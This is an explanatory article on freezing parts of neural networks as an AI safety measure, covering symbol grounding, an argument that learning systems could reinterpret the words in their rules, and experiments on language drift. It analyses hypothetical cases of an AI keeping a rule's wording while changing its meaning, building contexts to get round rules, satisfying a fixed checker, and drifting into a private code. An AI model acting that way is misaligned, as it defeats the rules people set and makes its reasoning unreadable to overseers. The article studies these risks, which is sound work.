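# Static neural modules as an AI safety measure

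## Networks, symbols and the parts that can change

A static neural module is a part of a neural network that stays fixed while the rest of the system keeps learning. Engineers fix parts of networks for practical reasons, such as saving computing time or preserving skills the network has learned. A few writers have proposed fixing the parts that handle perception, interpretation or both as a safety measure. They worry that an AI system that can learn can also change how it perceives the world and what it takes words to mean, including the words in the rules people give it. The idea draws on neural network engineering and on an older debate in philosophy and cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning.

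### A network in two parts

An artificial neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Take a very small one that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Its input, x, is the brightness of 100 pixels. The first part of the network, g, multiplies each pixel by a number of its own, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. It does this twice, with two different sets of multipliers, and so returns a pair of numbers, z = (z₁, z₂). Suppose that z₁ comes out high when the fur is dark and z₂ when the ears are pointed. The second part, h, combines the pair in the same manner into a single number y, which is high for a cat and low for a dog:

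y = h(g(x)), where g(x) = σ(Ax + a) and h(z) = σ(b·z + c).

Here σ is the squeezing function, A holds the 200 multipliers of g, b holds the two of h, and a and c contain three constants that shift the sums up or down. These 205 numbers are the network's parameters, or loosely its weights. Nobody chooses them by hand. A training program feeds the network a labelled photograph, computes an error L from the gap between y and the right answer, and moves every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the error:

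w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. Engineers call this gradient descent, and large language models come out of the same basic procedure with billions of weights.

The architecture specifies how many units there are, which feeds which, and what form of calculation each performs. The weights supply the numbers used in those calculations. A module is a part of the architecture with a definite input and output. In the small network, g is a perception module because it turns raw input into an internal code, z, and h is an interpretation module because it gives that code a meaning or a value. The code z is a representation.

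The two numbers in z have no labels. If an engineer swaps the two rows of A and the two entries of a, z₁ tracks the ears and z₂ tracks the fur. If the engineer also swaps the two entries of b, the network gives the same answer as before for every photograph. If b stays unchanged, h treats dark fur as pointed ears. What a representation stands for therefore depends on both how one part produces it and how another part uses it, so changing either part can cause a mismatch.

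### Changes in activations, weights and architecture

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on its way from input to output. They change with every input, while the weights that produce them stay the same. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) bases its account of brains and machines on this division. In that account, patterns of activity encode words and concepts, and connection weights learned from experience generate those patterns. In a language model, the activations depend on the context, which is all the text the model is processing at a given moment.

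After a change in weights, usually through training, the same photograph can yield a different z and a different y. A change in architecture alters the plan, for instance by adding a third unit to g or attaching a new module. Self-modification is when a system changes its own weights, code or architecture. Koch (2026), in *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?*, separately distinguishes these changes by their target, which may be a low-level rule, a rule that controls other rules, or the norm by which the system evaluates its own revisions. For example, changing a weight in g changes how g encodes a picture. But if a system uses y to decide which of its own changes to keep, changing a weight in h alters the standard for every later change.

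After release, a language model of 2026 normally changes only in its activations until the next release. *From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (Mao, 2026) describes current models as stateless across sessions, meaning that the network keeps nothing of a conversation after it ends. Users may still see behaviour change from week to week, partly because of memory features, in which software around the model saves notes as text and adds them to the input of later conversations. Tools also change the input. The model writes a request, a search engine or other program carries it out, and the result comes back as text. If θ stands for all the weights, the model computes f(x; θ) in one conversation and f(x plus notes plus results; θ) in another, with the same θ both times.

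The model's own writing has a similar effect. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares it to scratch paper, because once the model has written down the first step of a problem, that step is in the context and the model can use it in the second. An agent with permission to edit files can also rewrite the program around the model, including its instructions or its list of tools. That changes the structure of the larger system but not the network inside it. A company that fine-tunes a released model on its own data does change the weights, and in effect makes another model.

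Fixed weights leave room for large changes all the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked with Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. Their examples included prompts in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, so that the classifier would track factuality and not merely whichever answer the situation called for. Then they ran conversations through the model and computed a margin,

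margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the classifier's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the non-factual one. The margin is positive when the activations keep the two apart the right way round.

Over a conversation about machine consciousness, the margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but turned negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. This happened even when the researchers replayed a published conversation with a different model. A science-fiction story, clearly framed as a story, had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with the model taking up a role that the conversation suggests. Their classifier is separate from the model, so a reversed score does not necessarily mean that the model has revised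 a belief. Still, the model came to represent the same question and answer differently without any change to its weights.

A static module is a part of a neural system whose parameters and connections cannot change after a set point, even if the rest of the system keeps learning. A module g with parameters θ_g(t) at time t is static from time T onwards if its wiring stays the same and θ_g(t) = θ_g(T) for every later t. Its function stays constant, so the same complete input always gives the same representation, but its activations can still vary with the input. In a language model, the complete input includes the conversation so far, so an unaltered module can represent the same sentence differently at the start and end of a conversation. The trainable part is everything that learning or self-modification can still change, inside the network or around it.

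### Symbols and what they stand for

Silver and Mitchell define a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to some concept. The written word "peach" is a symbol, and the fruit is the concept it refers to. A reader's brain needs a code for each, and the two codes appear at different times in brain recordings. In the studies that Silver and Mitchell review, researchers could detect the length of a written word from brain activity about 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appeared. Traces of its meaning built up between roughly 150 and 450 milliseconds, by which time the trace of word length had faded. The English "house" and the Portuguese "casa" eventually produce nearly the same pattern of activity, so most of that pattern seems to represent the concept rather than the word.

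Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a machine could have such a connection. He had in mind classical AI programs, which store tokens and combine them by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. The tokens are about horses or chess only because people interpret them that way. Harnad compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols.

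In Harnad's own solution, a system first forms analogue copies of its sensory input, then filters them down to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from everything it might confuse them with. A name attached to such a filter is a grounded symbol. A system can combine grounded symbols to ground new ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first sight. Harnad proposed that a neural network find the features by adjusting its weights in response to feedback about names. In the notation of the small network, g does the filtering and h attaches the name. The grounding then lies in learned weights, and Harnad called the result provisional because the network finds features that separate only the alternatives it has encountered so far.

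Writers disagree about which systems the problem affects. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) contrasts Harnad's argument, which concerns only symbolic AI, with John Searle's earlier "Chinese room" argument, which Searle also aimed at neural networks. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Harnad's point to text in general, arguing that written words are symbols too and that a system with only text can interpret them only through other symbols.

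Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI alignment, replaced the question of principle with a measurement. On the definition in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, a variable S inside an agent is a symbol for a variable V in the world, within a set of environments E, if and only if knowing S allows one to predict V well within E. One way to measure this is mutual information,

I(S; V) = H(V) − H(V | S),

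where H(V) is the uncertainty about V, in bits, and H(V | S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows S.

Armstrong's example of a network trained on black cats and white dogs fits the small network well. With equal numbers of each, the network can rely on fur colour alone and never make a mistake. Its yes-or-no output then carries one bit of information about whether the animal is a cat and one bit about whether it is black. Armstrong holds that, in an environment where the two always go together, there is no answer to which one the output really means. If we add white cats and black dogs until all four combinations are equally common, the output still carries one bit about colour but none about species.

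Armstrong's account depends heavily on E, the set of environments. A thermostat's internal reading predicts the temperature well in a laboratory, but elsewhere somebody may leave the thermometer in the sun or swap the wire that leads from it, and then the reading is better described as a measure of electric current. A person who wants to know the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade, though a clever enough adversary could fool the person too. One reader of the post objected that Armstrong had assumed the hard part by starting from variables, since people understand a cup by using it long before they have a word for it. This objection counts more against the definition as a theory of meaning than as a test, and an engineer needs a test to find out whether an internal variable still tracks what it tracked last month.

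In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) imagines an encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. It still holds all its information in the statistical sense, but it is useless until somebody finds a translation key. He adds that an agent's features, and the links between those features and the world, develop through experience and can shift when new information arrives, as when a person learns that dogs and wolves differ in ways that matter. Some programs cannot tolerate such shifts. *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder* (2019) concerns networks that turn observations into true-or-false propositions for a symbolic reasoner. The paper argues that reasoning with a proposition is fruitless if its meaning changes often and without warning. A good set of symbols therefore has to be stable as well as accurate.

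### The proposal

The safety proposal is to fix g, h or both, and let the rest learn. If g is static, the same input always produces the same representation, but h can change how it interprets that representation. If h is static, the system interprets and values representations in a fixed way, but g can change which representations h receives. If both are static, the small network can't learn anything more, so the proposal needs another trainable part, such as a planner p that chooses an action p(g(x), h(g(x))). *Beyond Reactive Governance*, a contributor's post on a European Commission discussion site and not an official position, calls for a direct version of this, a constant reference vector inside the model that gradient descent never changes. In *Position Paper*, Lin, Xu and Li (2025) argue that a learning system can obey a rule's wording while giving its words new meanings, and they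 pose as an open problem how people might convert symbolic rules into neural structures and implant them in the system.

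## The argument that rules fail when meanings can change

Lin and colleagues make the most detailed case for worrying about shifting meanings. They posted a first version of their preprint in August 2025 and a longer one in November, both labelled "not peer-reviewed". They argue from definitions, analogies and everyday examples, and they apply the argument to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In all of these, people express what they want through symbols, directly or indirectly. Lin and colleagues think that a system that learns can escape any constraint expressed this way.

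### From a written rule to a broken one

People write rules in symbols, which, like Harnad's tokens, have no meaning of their own. There are also far more concepts than words, so every word has to cover many of them. Even a proper name such as "Peter" doesn't specify which period of Peter's life the speaker means. Lin and colleagues call a language with this property a class-based symbolic system.

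A reader therefore needs something besides the word. In their account, training first attaches meanings to a symbol and context then selects among them:

symbol + context → meaning.

Context here combines the agent's state of mind with its surroundings. If there is too little of it, the reader gets a set of possible meanings instead of one. Their example is the expression "1.11 > 1.9", which is false for decimal numbers but true for software versions, where 1.11 comes after 1.9. (Both versions of the preprint mistakenly make it true in both cases, which spoils the example, though the point about context survives.)

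The contexts in which a rule must apply vary without limit, so nobody who writes one can list them all. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with an order to kill a woman, which is plainly unacceptable on its own. They then add, one sentence at a time, that the world is virtual, that it is a prison, that only death there can wake her, and that waking her will save her from being killed in the real world. With these additions, the same wording describes a rescue.

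Lin and colleagues define a learning system as one that can add new symbols and create new meanings for the symbols it has. Such a system can supply the new context itself. If people tell it not to harm humans, it could come to use "harm" or "humans" in a new sense, and then follow the rule as worded while doing what those people meant to forbid. Lin and colleagues picture a rule as a cage made of words, which a system replaces when it changes their meanings. They distinguish this from reward hacking, in which a system finds a hole in the cage by exploiting a gap in a badly specified goal.

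They give no formula for this step, but the notation of the small network can express it. Let x describe the outcome of an action, and let H_t(x) = h_t(g_t(x)) be the system's score, at time t, for how far that outcome counts as harm. The rule allows any action that scores below ½, and its authors had the score at time 0 in mind. The system then keeps to the wording and breaks the substance whenever

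H₀(x) ≥ ½ and H_t(x) < ½.

A change in either g or h can cause this. If both are static from time 0, H_t(x) equals H₀(x) for every complete input x, so this particular failure can't happen. This is why static modules appeal to anyone who accepts the argument.

Lin and colleagues assume that training can solve Harnad's grounding problem and ask whether the connection between symbol and world lasts. They call the bond between a symbol and its meaning symbolic stickiness, and the bond between one concept and others conceptual stickiness. A system would lose symbolic stickiness if "harm" came to cover broken bones but not poisoning. It would lose conceptual stickiness if the word kept its full meaning but the system no longer connected harm with things to avoid. Lin and colleagues also think that descriptive compounds hold their meanings more firmly than loanwords do. The Chinese word for zebra,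 for example, is literally "striped horse", so a learner can work out the meaning from the parts.

Their notion of stickiness also includes how hard it is to change a meaning and whether the change is legitimate. They don't want to prevent every change, because a system that could never extend a meaning could not create anything new, and they suspect that there is a best balance between stickiness and creativity. They also describe a world without this problem, where every concept has its own symbol, something like a QR code, and the people who wrote the rules have foreseen every situation. An AI system would only have to recognise symbols and look up what to do, so grounding would be the only remaining difficulty. But people could not tell such symbols apart, let alone remember them or talk with them.

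### Two languages and the Triangle Problem

A word can lose its original meaning only if it once had that meaning, and Lin and colleagues doubt that people can tell from a system's behaviour whether it did. They distinguish tool language from thinking language. Tool language is what an agent uses to express itself or act in the physical world, such as words, gestures, code and instruments. Thinking language is the internal system of concepts that drives it. In a neural network, thinking language consists of vectors, so it corresponds to the small network's output, z.

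A speaker compresses a thought into words and a listener rebuilds it. "My apple" is a particular fruit to its owner, a partly remembered fruit to someone who has seen it, and an imaginary one to a stranger. People usually rebuild each other's thoughts well enough to converse because they have similar bodies and live in the same world. Language models instead learn the relations among words first and attach meanings later, if at all. Lin and colleagues argue that getting a model to reason in written steps doesn't solve this problem, because the steps are one more layer of tool language on top of the vectors the network computes with.

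They call this gap the Triangle Problem. X is the space of symbols, Y is what an agent builds with them, such as sentences, and Z is the space of concepts. Humans and AI systems meet in X and Y, where an exchange can seem reasonable to both sides, but that doesn't guarantee that their concepts occupy similar positions in Z.

The first version of the problem is about those positions. A machine with no experience of sleep might represent the sentence "I wake up, work, and sleep every day" as something like "I turn on, work, turn off every day", which at least preserves the cycle. It might instead represent it as a string of unrelated qualities, such as Lin and colleagues' example, "low temperature, blue, sweet, useful". With either representation, the machine could talk fluently about its routine.

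Two agents can differ in what they take a word to refer to, or in the attributes they use to represent its referent. A person blind from birth and a sighted person talk about the same objects through different attributes, and they mostly understand each other. In the extreme case, an AI system might use attributes that have no human counterpart, and would then share only words with humans. An agent can also get the attributes right but attach them to the wrong thing.

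Lin and colleagues illustrate this last mistake with an anecdote told as a childhood memory. In a school textbook story, a Soviet military dog died and people sent its body back to its motherland. A classmate asked why they had sent it to China. The class's textbooks had always used "motherland" to mean China, so the classmate thought it was a name for that country, and the error had made no difference until that day. As with Armstrong's black cats and white dogs, the training environment leaves the meaning ambiguous, and an unusual example exposes the ambiguity.

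The second version of the Triangle Problem is about what an agent does next with its concepts, which Lin and colleagues call the growth of a state in context. Two agents may accept the same sentence and then draw different conclusions or take different actions. Lin and colleagues hold that even well-aligned starting concepts cannot guarantee similar growth, especially over longer chains of steps. An AI system that takes many steps on its own would therefore have more room to diverge than one that answers a single question.

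Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when someone acts on another person's behalf but has interests of their own, as an estate agent may prefer a quick sale to a good price. Lin and colleagues conclude from their argument that a version of this problem can arise without any conflict of interest. An AI system could have no goals except its user's and still do damage, because it misjudges how its actions will affect that user and counts the result as help.

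If they are right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about meaning, because a mistaken concept may work perfectly well in what they call the deliberately manufactured world of a test. They would prefer to compare concepts directly, by training AI systems on recordings of human brain activity from brain–computer interfaces. They expect this to help with the positions of concepts and with symbolic stickiness, but not to settle how concepts relate to each other or what an agent does with them next. The comparison is still only a plan, so the Triangle Problem remains a possibility that nobody has measured in the way they propose.

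### Why meanings hold in people

People can also learn new meanings, yet laws and promises bind them reasonably well. To explain this, Lin and colleagues distinguish static from dynamic symbolic systems, a contrast that is prominent in the November version but absent from the August abstract. In a static system, designers fix the symbols, their meanings and the permitted operations, and running the system does not change them. A pocket calculator, for example, cannot change the meaning of the plus sign to "multiply". In a dynamic system, the agent constructs meanings from context each time. Lin and colleagues classify both humans and neural networks as dynamic.

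A rule binds a static system because the machinery carries out the definition, but it has to bind a dynamic system in some other way. Lin and colleagues point out that a person is physically able to write "1 + 1 = 3". People refrain because they sense that the equation is wrong and know that others will reject it. When they do mathematics, they behave almost like a static system, but only because they hold very firmly to the definitions.

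Lin and colleagues therefore argue that costs make rules effective among people. Some costs are external, such as punishment, and others are internal, such as shame or injured self-esteem. They trace both kinds to inheritance. They call anything that carries a function an "organ", whether or not it is biological. Perceptual organs determine which features of the world an agent notices, and operational organs determine what it can do, in the world or in imagination. Humans also inherit what they call value knowledge, inborn evaluations such as the liking for certain tastes and smells. These evaluations make some things feel relevant or right before any reasoning starts.

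People acquire concepts later, through experience. A concept joined to value knowledge makes a belief, and beliefs move people to act. Because people inherit similar organs, they tend to evaluate things alike, and their words stay roughly aligned. Society also helps keep meanings aligned. If one person decides that "theft" no longer includes taking bicycles, the police will still treat it as theft.

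Lin and colleagues see nothing equivalent in present AI systems. A language model can describe shame, but they think it has no structure like the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that they believe lets people feel such things as shame. They also think it has no inborn preferences that would keep it from accepting a new meaning. They write that it can learn anything, which they regard as the danger.

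Lin and colleagues' own examples make the inherited part of this explanation look weaker than they suggest. The classmate who misunderstood "motherland" had much the same organs as everyone else in the room, as they acknowledge. They also think that people who grew up in a world rigged to show that one and one make three would believe it as firmly as we believe the usual sum. In both cases, the world the learner grew up in settled the meaning, rather than the learner's organs, and the classroom gave the classmate a chance to be corrected. Human definitions also change, through general agreement or by decision of an authority, so their stickiness depends partly on who may change them and how. A fixed structure inside an AI system could imitate the inherited evaluations, but not the part other people play in correcting misunderstandings and controlling changes in meaning.

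### What they want to build

In an appendix to the preprint, Lin and colleagues go beyond the open problem of implanting rules as neural structures. They say that architectural dynamism, a system's capacity to reshape or generate its own "neural organs", could be "extremely dangerous", and they advocate "static neural network architectures".

These architectures would contain the dimensions that the system attends to, its inborn evaluations of them, and the weights and relationships of the whole organ-like network. The system would learn its concepts on top of this base. Lin and colleagues suggest, as a model, artificial organs that perform the functions of the prefrontal cortex, so that the system would perceive breaking a rule as a loss. They also ask whether an AI system needs something like pain, including moral pain, as a reaction to the world that does not depend on words and so leaves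 nothing to reinterpret.

All this is meant to give the system what they call a genuine utility function. A utility function is the score by which an agent ranks outcomes. They think human feedback produces only a pseudo-utility function, a set of preferences that training adds on top of a network that would have learned any others just as easily. They compare this to schooling. A genuine utility function would be built into the architecture before the system forms its first concepts. It would influence what the system accepts as it learns, whereas present methods let the model accept everything and try to shape the result through the data.

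In terms of the small network, the attended dimensions belong to g and the evaluations to h, while "weights and relationships" matches the parameters and connections that define a static module. On this reading, Lin and colleagues propose to fix both perception and interpretation. This mapping is an inference, however, and so is any more specific design. In the passage that makes the proposal, they name no layers, training procedure or point after which the weights should stay constant. They also write that evaluations acquired later allow "partial modification", apparently of the inborn base, which would then not be strictly static. They do clearly propose a built-in structure of perception and evaluation that comes before learning and that the system cannot rebuild at will.

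Lin and colleagues prefer fixed modules inside the network to a fixed checker around it. In some neuro-symbolic designs, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, a program written in a formal language inspects the network's output and blocks anything that violates a rule. They accept that this effectively stops the network from rewriting its instructions. But they object that the network can use the checker's language correctly, as it would any other tool language, while its own concepts differ from those of the people who wrote the checker. This objection is also relevant to their own proposal. If trainable parts of the network can shape the inputs to a fixed module, they may learn to satisfy the module in the same way.

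Lin and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of the proposal. They define an agent as self-aware if it can learn and has self-interest that arises from its structure. An organ that makes some outcomes hurt could give the system such an interest, since it would have something to protect. They list as an open question how to build the organ without creating an ordinary principal–agent problem. The organ is meant to keep systems from misunderstanding their users, but a system that has one might understand its users and still pursue its own interests.

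Partly for this reason, they also want to limit what AI systems can do. They describe a tension between safety, thinking language and tool language, which they call the Symbolic Safety Impossible Trinity. They treat safety as a problem of role design, in which people would have to decide how much of each language a system needs for a given role. A system that advises doctors, for instance, might have rich medical concepts but be able to act only through text. This limits the damage that a misunderstood rule can cause, whether or not any part of the network is fixed.

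### How much of the argument holds

Lin and colleagues use reasoning and illustrations to support the central step, in which a system gives a rule's words new meanings. One of the few observations of a real model concerns "yínháng", the Chinese word for a financial bank. When asked for examples of ambiguous Chinese words, an OpenAI model answered that this one can also mean the bank of a river, which is true only of the English word. When asked directly whether "yínháng" can mean a riverbank, the model answered no. This shows that a model can use a word in a sense it would reject if asked about it. But the model mixed up two languages, and it had no rule to evade.

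If training can attach a meaning to "harm", further training can presumably alter it, but that doesn't mean it will. How often this happens, and whether it defeats rules, depends on the system and on how people train it. Lin and colleagues accept that current methods achieve good alignment, but doubt that it will last through long contact with the open world. They also mention research that found it hard to remove a concept completely from AI systems, which fits poorly with the idea that meanings in a network are easy to detach. Only experiments that follow representations through continued training can show how large the effect is.

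The argument is also stronger for some words than for others. Lin and colleagues discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. They reply that such networks describe the same objects from different angles, and they accept that a shared physical world gives humans and machines common ground in natural science. They worry mainly about social and moral concepts, which they think depend on an inner life that AI systems can't observe. That would make "temperature" a fairly safe word to use in a rule and "dignity" a risky one. It also makes the module harder to build, because the words that most need a fixed meaning are the ones whose meanings are hardest for designers to check.

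A more serious difficulty for static modules lies in the role of context. When Lin and colleagues describe how an AI system gets round a rule, they usually have it construct a new context, and this requires no change in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale in a model with fixed weights. In the notation used above, the complete input consists of the outcome x and a context c, and the system can help to write c. Then

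H(x, c) ≥ ½ and H(x, c′) < ½

can both be true of the same outcome, with every weight in place. A designer could respond by giving the static part only inputs that the rest of the system cannot write, such as raw sensor readings. That is a further requirement, which freezing alone doesn't meet.

The distinction between static and dynamic systems is unclear here too. In a footnote, Lin and colleagues count a trained network that no longer learns after deployment as static. Yet such a network still assembles meanings from context, which is how they define dynamic systems. They add that new results often expose loopholes in how people constructed a static system. So even a completely frozen model would not be safe by their standards, because its designers can't have anticipated every situation it will meet.

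Lin and colleagues state that some failures, including logical loopholes and the collapse of a belief under what they call advanced concepts, involve no change in what symbols mean. If an AI system became convinced that the world is a simulation, "kill" would still mean what it meant before, and a static module would still recognise a killing correctly. But the system might conclude that the rule against killing has no point in a world where nobody really dies. In another of their examples, a proof of determinism might undermine the idea of responsibility without altering the definition of any moral term.

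This concession matters even more because Lin and colleagues describe learning in general as essentially a process of addition. In their account, what looks like a changed meaning is a new meaning in a new context, and the old one remains. If so, a module that preserves the old concept of harm does not prevent the trainable part from forming a second concept and acting on that one. The preserved concept protects people only if the system's decisions have to pass through it, which depends on how the whole system is wired, not on whether the module's weights stay constant.

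Finally, a static module preserves whatever it contains when it is fixed. Lin and colleagues treat constraint failure as a problem of keeping meanings stable more than of supplying them, so freezing fits their diagnosis. But according to their Triangle Problem, people can't tell from fluent behaviour whether a system has the right meanings to keep. The classmate's idea of "motherland" passed every test until the story of the dog. If the idea had been static by then, the question would still have revealed the mistake, but the classmate could not have learned from the answer. Designers would therefore need a way to check a module's concepts before fixing it, without relying on the situations in which it was trained. Lin and colleagues suggest comparing the concepts with recordings from human brains, but this method does not yet exist in usable form.

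## Evidence that meanings drift during training

Networks change what words stand for when their training doesn't reward them for keeping the old meaning. The clearest evidence comes from research on language drift, in which networks first learn ordinary language, then train on a task and gradually stop using the language normally. The researchers wanted conversational systems that people could understand and didn't propose static modules as a safety measure. But they tracked how networks used words as training continued, which Lin and colleagues don't do in their argument about stickiness.

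### Two translators and their private English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a relay of two small translation networks. The first turns French into English, and the second turns that English into German. Each network trained separately on TED talks, so the messages between them began as English. Then the two trained together on captions of 30,000 photographs. The second network learned from the correct German captions, while the first received a reward,

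R = log p(correct German caption | English message),

where p is the probability the second network gives to that caption after reading the message. The reward doesn't depend on whether the message is good English. The photographs had English captions too, but Lee and colleagues kept these aside to measure how far the messages had moved.

They scored both languages with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. During joint training, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a photograph of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second network turned this into a nearly correct German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

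Both bad grammar and wrong words lower BLEU, so these scores don't prove that any meaning changed. Better evidence comes from one pair of networks, which used "punk" for "child". Among 35 test captions whose human English version contained "child", the first network wrote "punk" 15 times. No training text had linked the two words, so the networks must have acquired the new meaning during joint training. In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, the German still had the correct word, "Kind".

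As with the matching swaps in the small cat-and-dog network, training changed both the first network's name for a child and how the second network interpreted that name, so the German output didn't get worse. The change would cause errors only outside the two networks, such as when a person read the messages using the old meanings or a filter searched them for the word "child". This fits Lin and colleagues' claim that good performance is weak evidence about meaning.

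However, the experiment supports only part of their argument. The networks had no rule to evade, and they kept the concept of a child well enough to translate it. They lost only the usual link between the concept and its English name. They were also tiny by present standards, with a single layer of 256 units on each side, and their English was poor from the start.

### What held the words in place

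Lee and colleagues tried to stop the drift by adding two judges to the reward:

R = log p(German | message) + β₁ log p(message) + β₂ log p(photograph | message).

The second term comes from a language model and is high when the message looks like ordinary English. The third comes from a network that matches captions to photographs and is high when the message fits the right picture. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weights of these two terms. Both models were already trained, and the joint training adjusted only the translators.

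With a language model trained on Wikipedia articles as the only constraint, English recovered from 12.38 to 21.63. Adding the link to photographs raised it to 23.65, and German also improved slightly, from 26.88 to 27.87. The photographs alone brought English back only to 14.20. Lee and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary message about two elephants and a lion. The language model constraint could be satisfied by "democracy is a political system", which is perfect English with the wrong content, while the link to photographs could be satisfied by "a pair of elephants and a large feline", which has different words but the right animals. In their results, the language model alone restored "a old man in a jacket" but not the jacket's colour, which returned when the photographs were added. Some substitutions like "punk" also remained with the language model alone, but Lee and colleagues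 saw none with both constraints.

The language model mainly preserved the form of English, and the photographs helped tie the words to what they described. Both judges stayed constant, but neither was a module inside the translators, and they influenced them only through the reward. The finished system could run without the judges.

Lee and colleagues also tested a static module by freezing the first translator, so its English score stayed at 27.18. The German score reached 22.37, compared with 24.51 when both translators could change and 28.08 in the best run with both judges. Even with the first translator frozen, the second could still change how it reads the messages, and the English score would not reflect this because it measures only the messages themselves.

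*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy that needs no fixed judge. The procedure starts with a pretrained student network and copies it to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the task for a while, then writes messages that the student learns to imitate for a limited number of steps. A copy of the improved student becomes the next teacher. A student with little time to imitate picks up regular patterns more easily than one-off oddities, so each round should filter out some of the drift. The filter may be less effective against a consistent swap such as "punk" for "child", because that is also a regular pattern, although the student does start from the older usage.

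Lu and colleagues first studied drift in an artificial game where a sender describes objects using 25 words with known meanings, and a receiver reconstructs the objects. Each object has five properties with five possible values each. Both networks began with about 65 per cent accuracy. After ordinary training on the task, the receiver reconstructed more properties than the sender named correctly, so it was recovering some of the intended properties from wrong words. Lu and colleagues' plot of word probabilities for one property value shows a neighbouring word slowly replacing the correct one during training.

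They then repeated the French–English–German relay with a different training method, which passes the error signal back through the message itself. To tell strange English from lost content, they used a separate language model to score how improbable the English was and a separate image network to pick the right photograph out of 20 from the message alone. Guessing would succeed 5 per cent of the time. They did not use either network in the training that the table reports.

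| Training in the relay of Lu and colleagues | German (BLEU) | English (BLEU) | Improbability of the English | Right photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| First translator frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task only, with a limit on message length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Task mixed equally with human translations | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
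| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Drift appeared again under the new method, but its size depended on the details of the setup. Lee and colleagues had also limited message length, yet their English score still fell to 12.38, compared with 23.41 under the new method. People noticed the drift too. Volunteers who could see the French sentence preferred the pretrained network's English to the task-only network's in three out of four comparisons.

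Seeded iterated learning gave the best German and kept the English at its original level, so a fixed component isn't the only way to prevent drift. But when Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and resumed ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate at once while the task score kept rising. Preventing drift for a time didn't remove the tendency towards a private language, which is a point in favour of fixing something permanently.

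A fixed reference can also fail if training uses it badly. Lu and colleagues tried to keep the distribution of the sender's messages, P, close to that of a fixed language model, Q, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = −H(P) − E_P[log Q],

where H(P) measures how varied the messages are and the last term is their average log-probability under Q. Minimising the whole expression therefore rewards variety as well as probable English. The result was worse than no remedy at all, in both languages. When they dropped the variety term, the same language model did reduce drift, though less than seeded iterated learning did.

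The other remedies also had drawbacks. Mixing in human translations protected English better when the translations had more weight, but at five times the weight of the task, the German score fell to 24.64. A follow-up by Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, reports that the mixing method can collapse late in training, and that seeded iterated learning gives lower probability to human-written text. The follow-up combines the two methods to reduce both weaknesses.

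### Odd wording and changed meaning

Lu and colleagues distinguish three forms of drift. In structural drift, a sentence loses redundant grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, a word changes its meaning, as when "an old teaching" comes to mean an old man. In functional drift, language leads to unexpected actions, as when an agent agrees on one deal and then carries out another. Functional drift most resembles breaking a rule, but neither relay experiment measured it.

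A reader who has not trained alongside the writer can help to separate structural from semantic drift. Let S(h, g) be how well a reader h recovers the content of messages from a writer g. The amount that the original reader h₀ loses by time t is

loss = S(h₀, g₀) − S(h₀, g_t).

If the messages look strange but the loss is small, their wording has changed more than their meaning. If the loss is large but the reader trained with the writer still does well, the two have developed a private code. The image network in Lu and colleagues' experiment served as an independent reader, and its success rate fell from 21.9 to 9.7 per cent under task-only training. Part of that fall may be due to broken grammar rather than changed meaning.

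The row with the length limit shows that text can become strange and still keep most of its content. The English there was almost as improbable as without the limit, but the image network found the right photograph nearly as often as before training. Lee and colleagues found that more fluent text can preserve less of the content. Messages trained with the language model alone looked slightly more like ordinary English than messages trained with both judges, but they matched the human captions less well.

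This matters for language models that reason in writing, where one network both writes and reads the steps. If reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, it encourages steps that are useful to the model but doesn't directly reward making them clear to anyone else. The relay had the same structure, so one might expect the same drift, though this extrapolates from networks that were far smaller and knew far less English.

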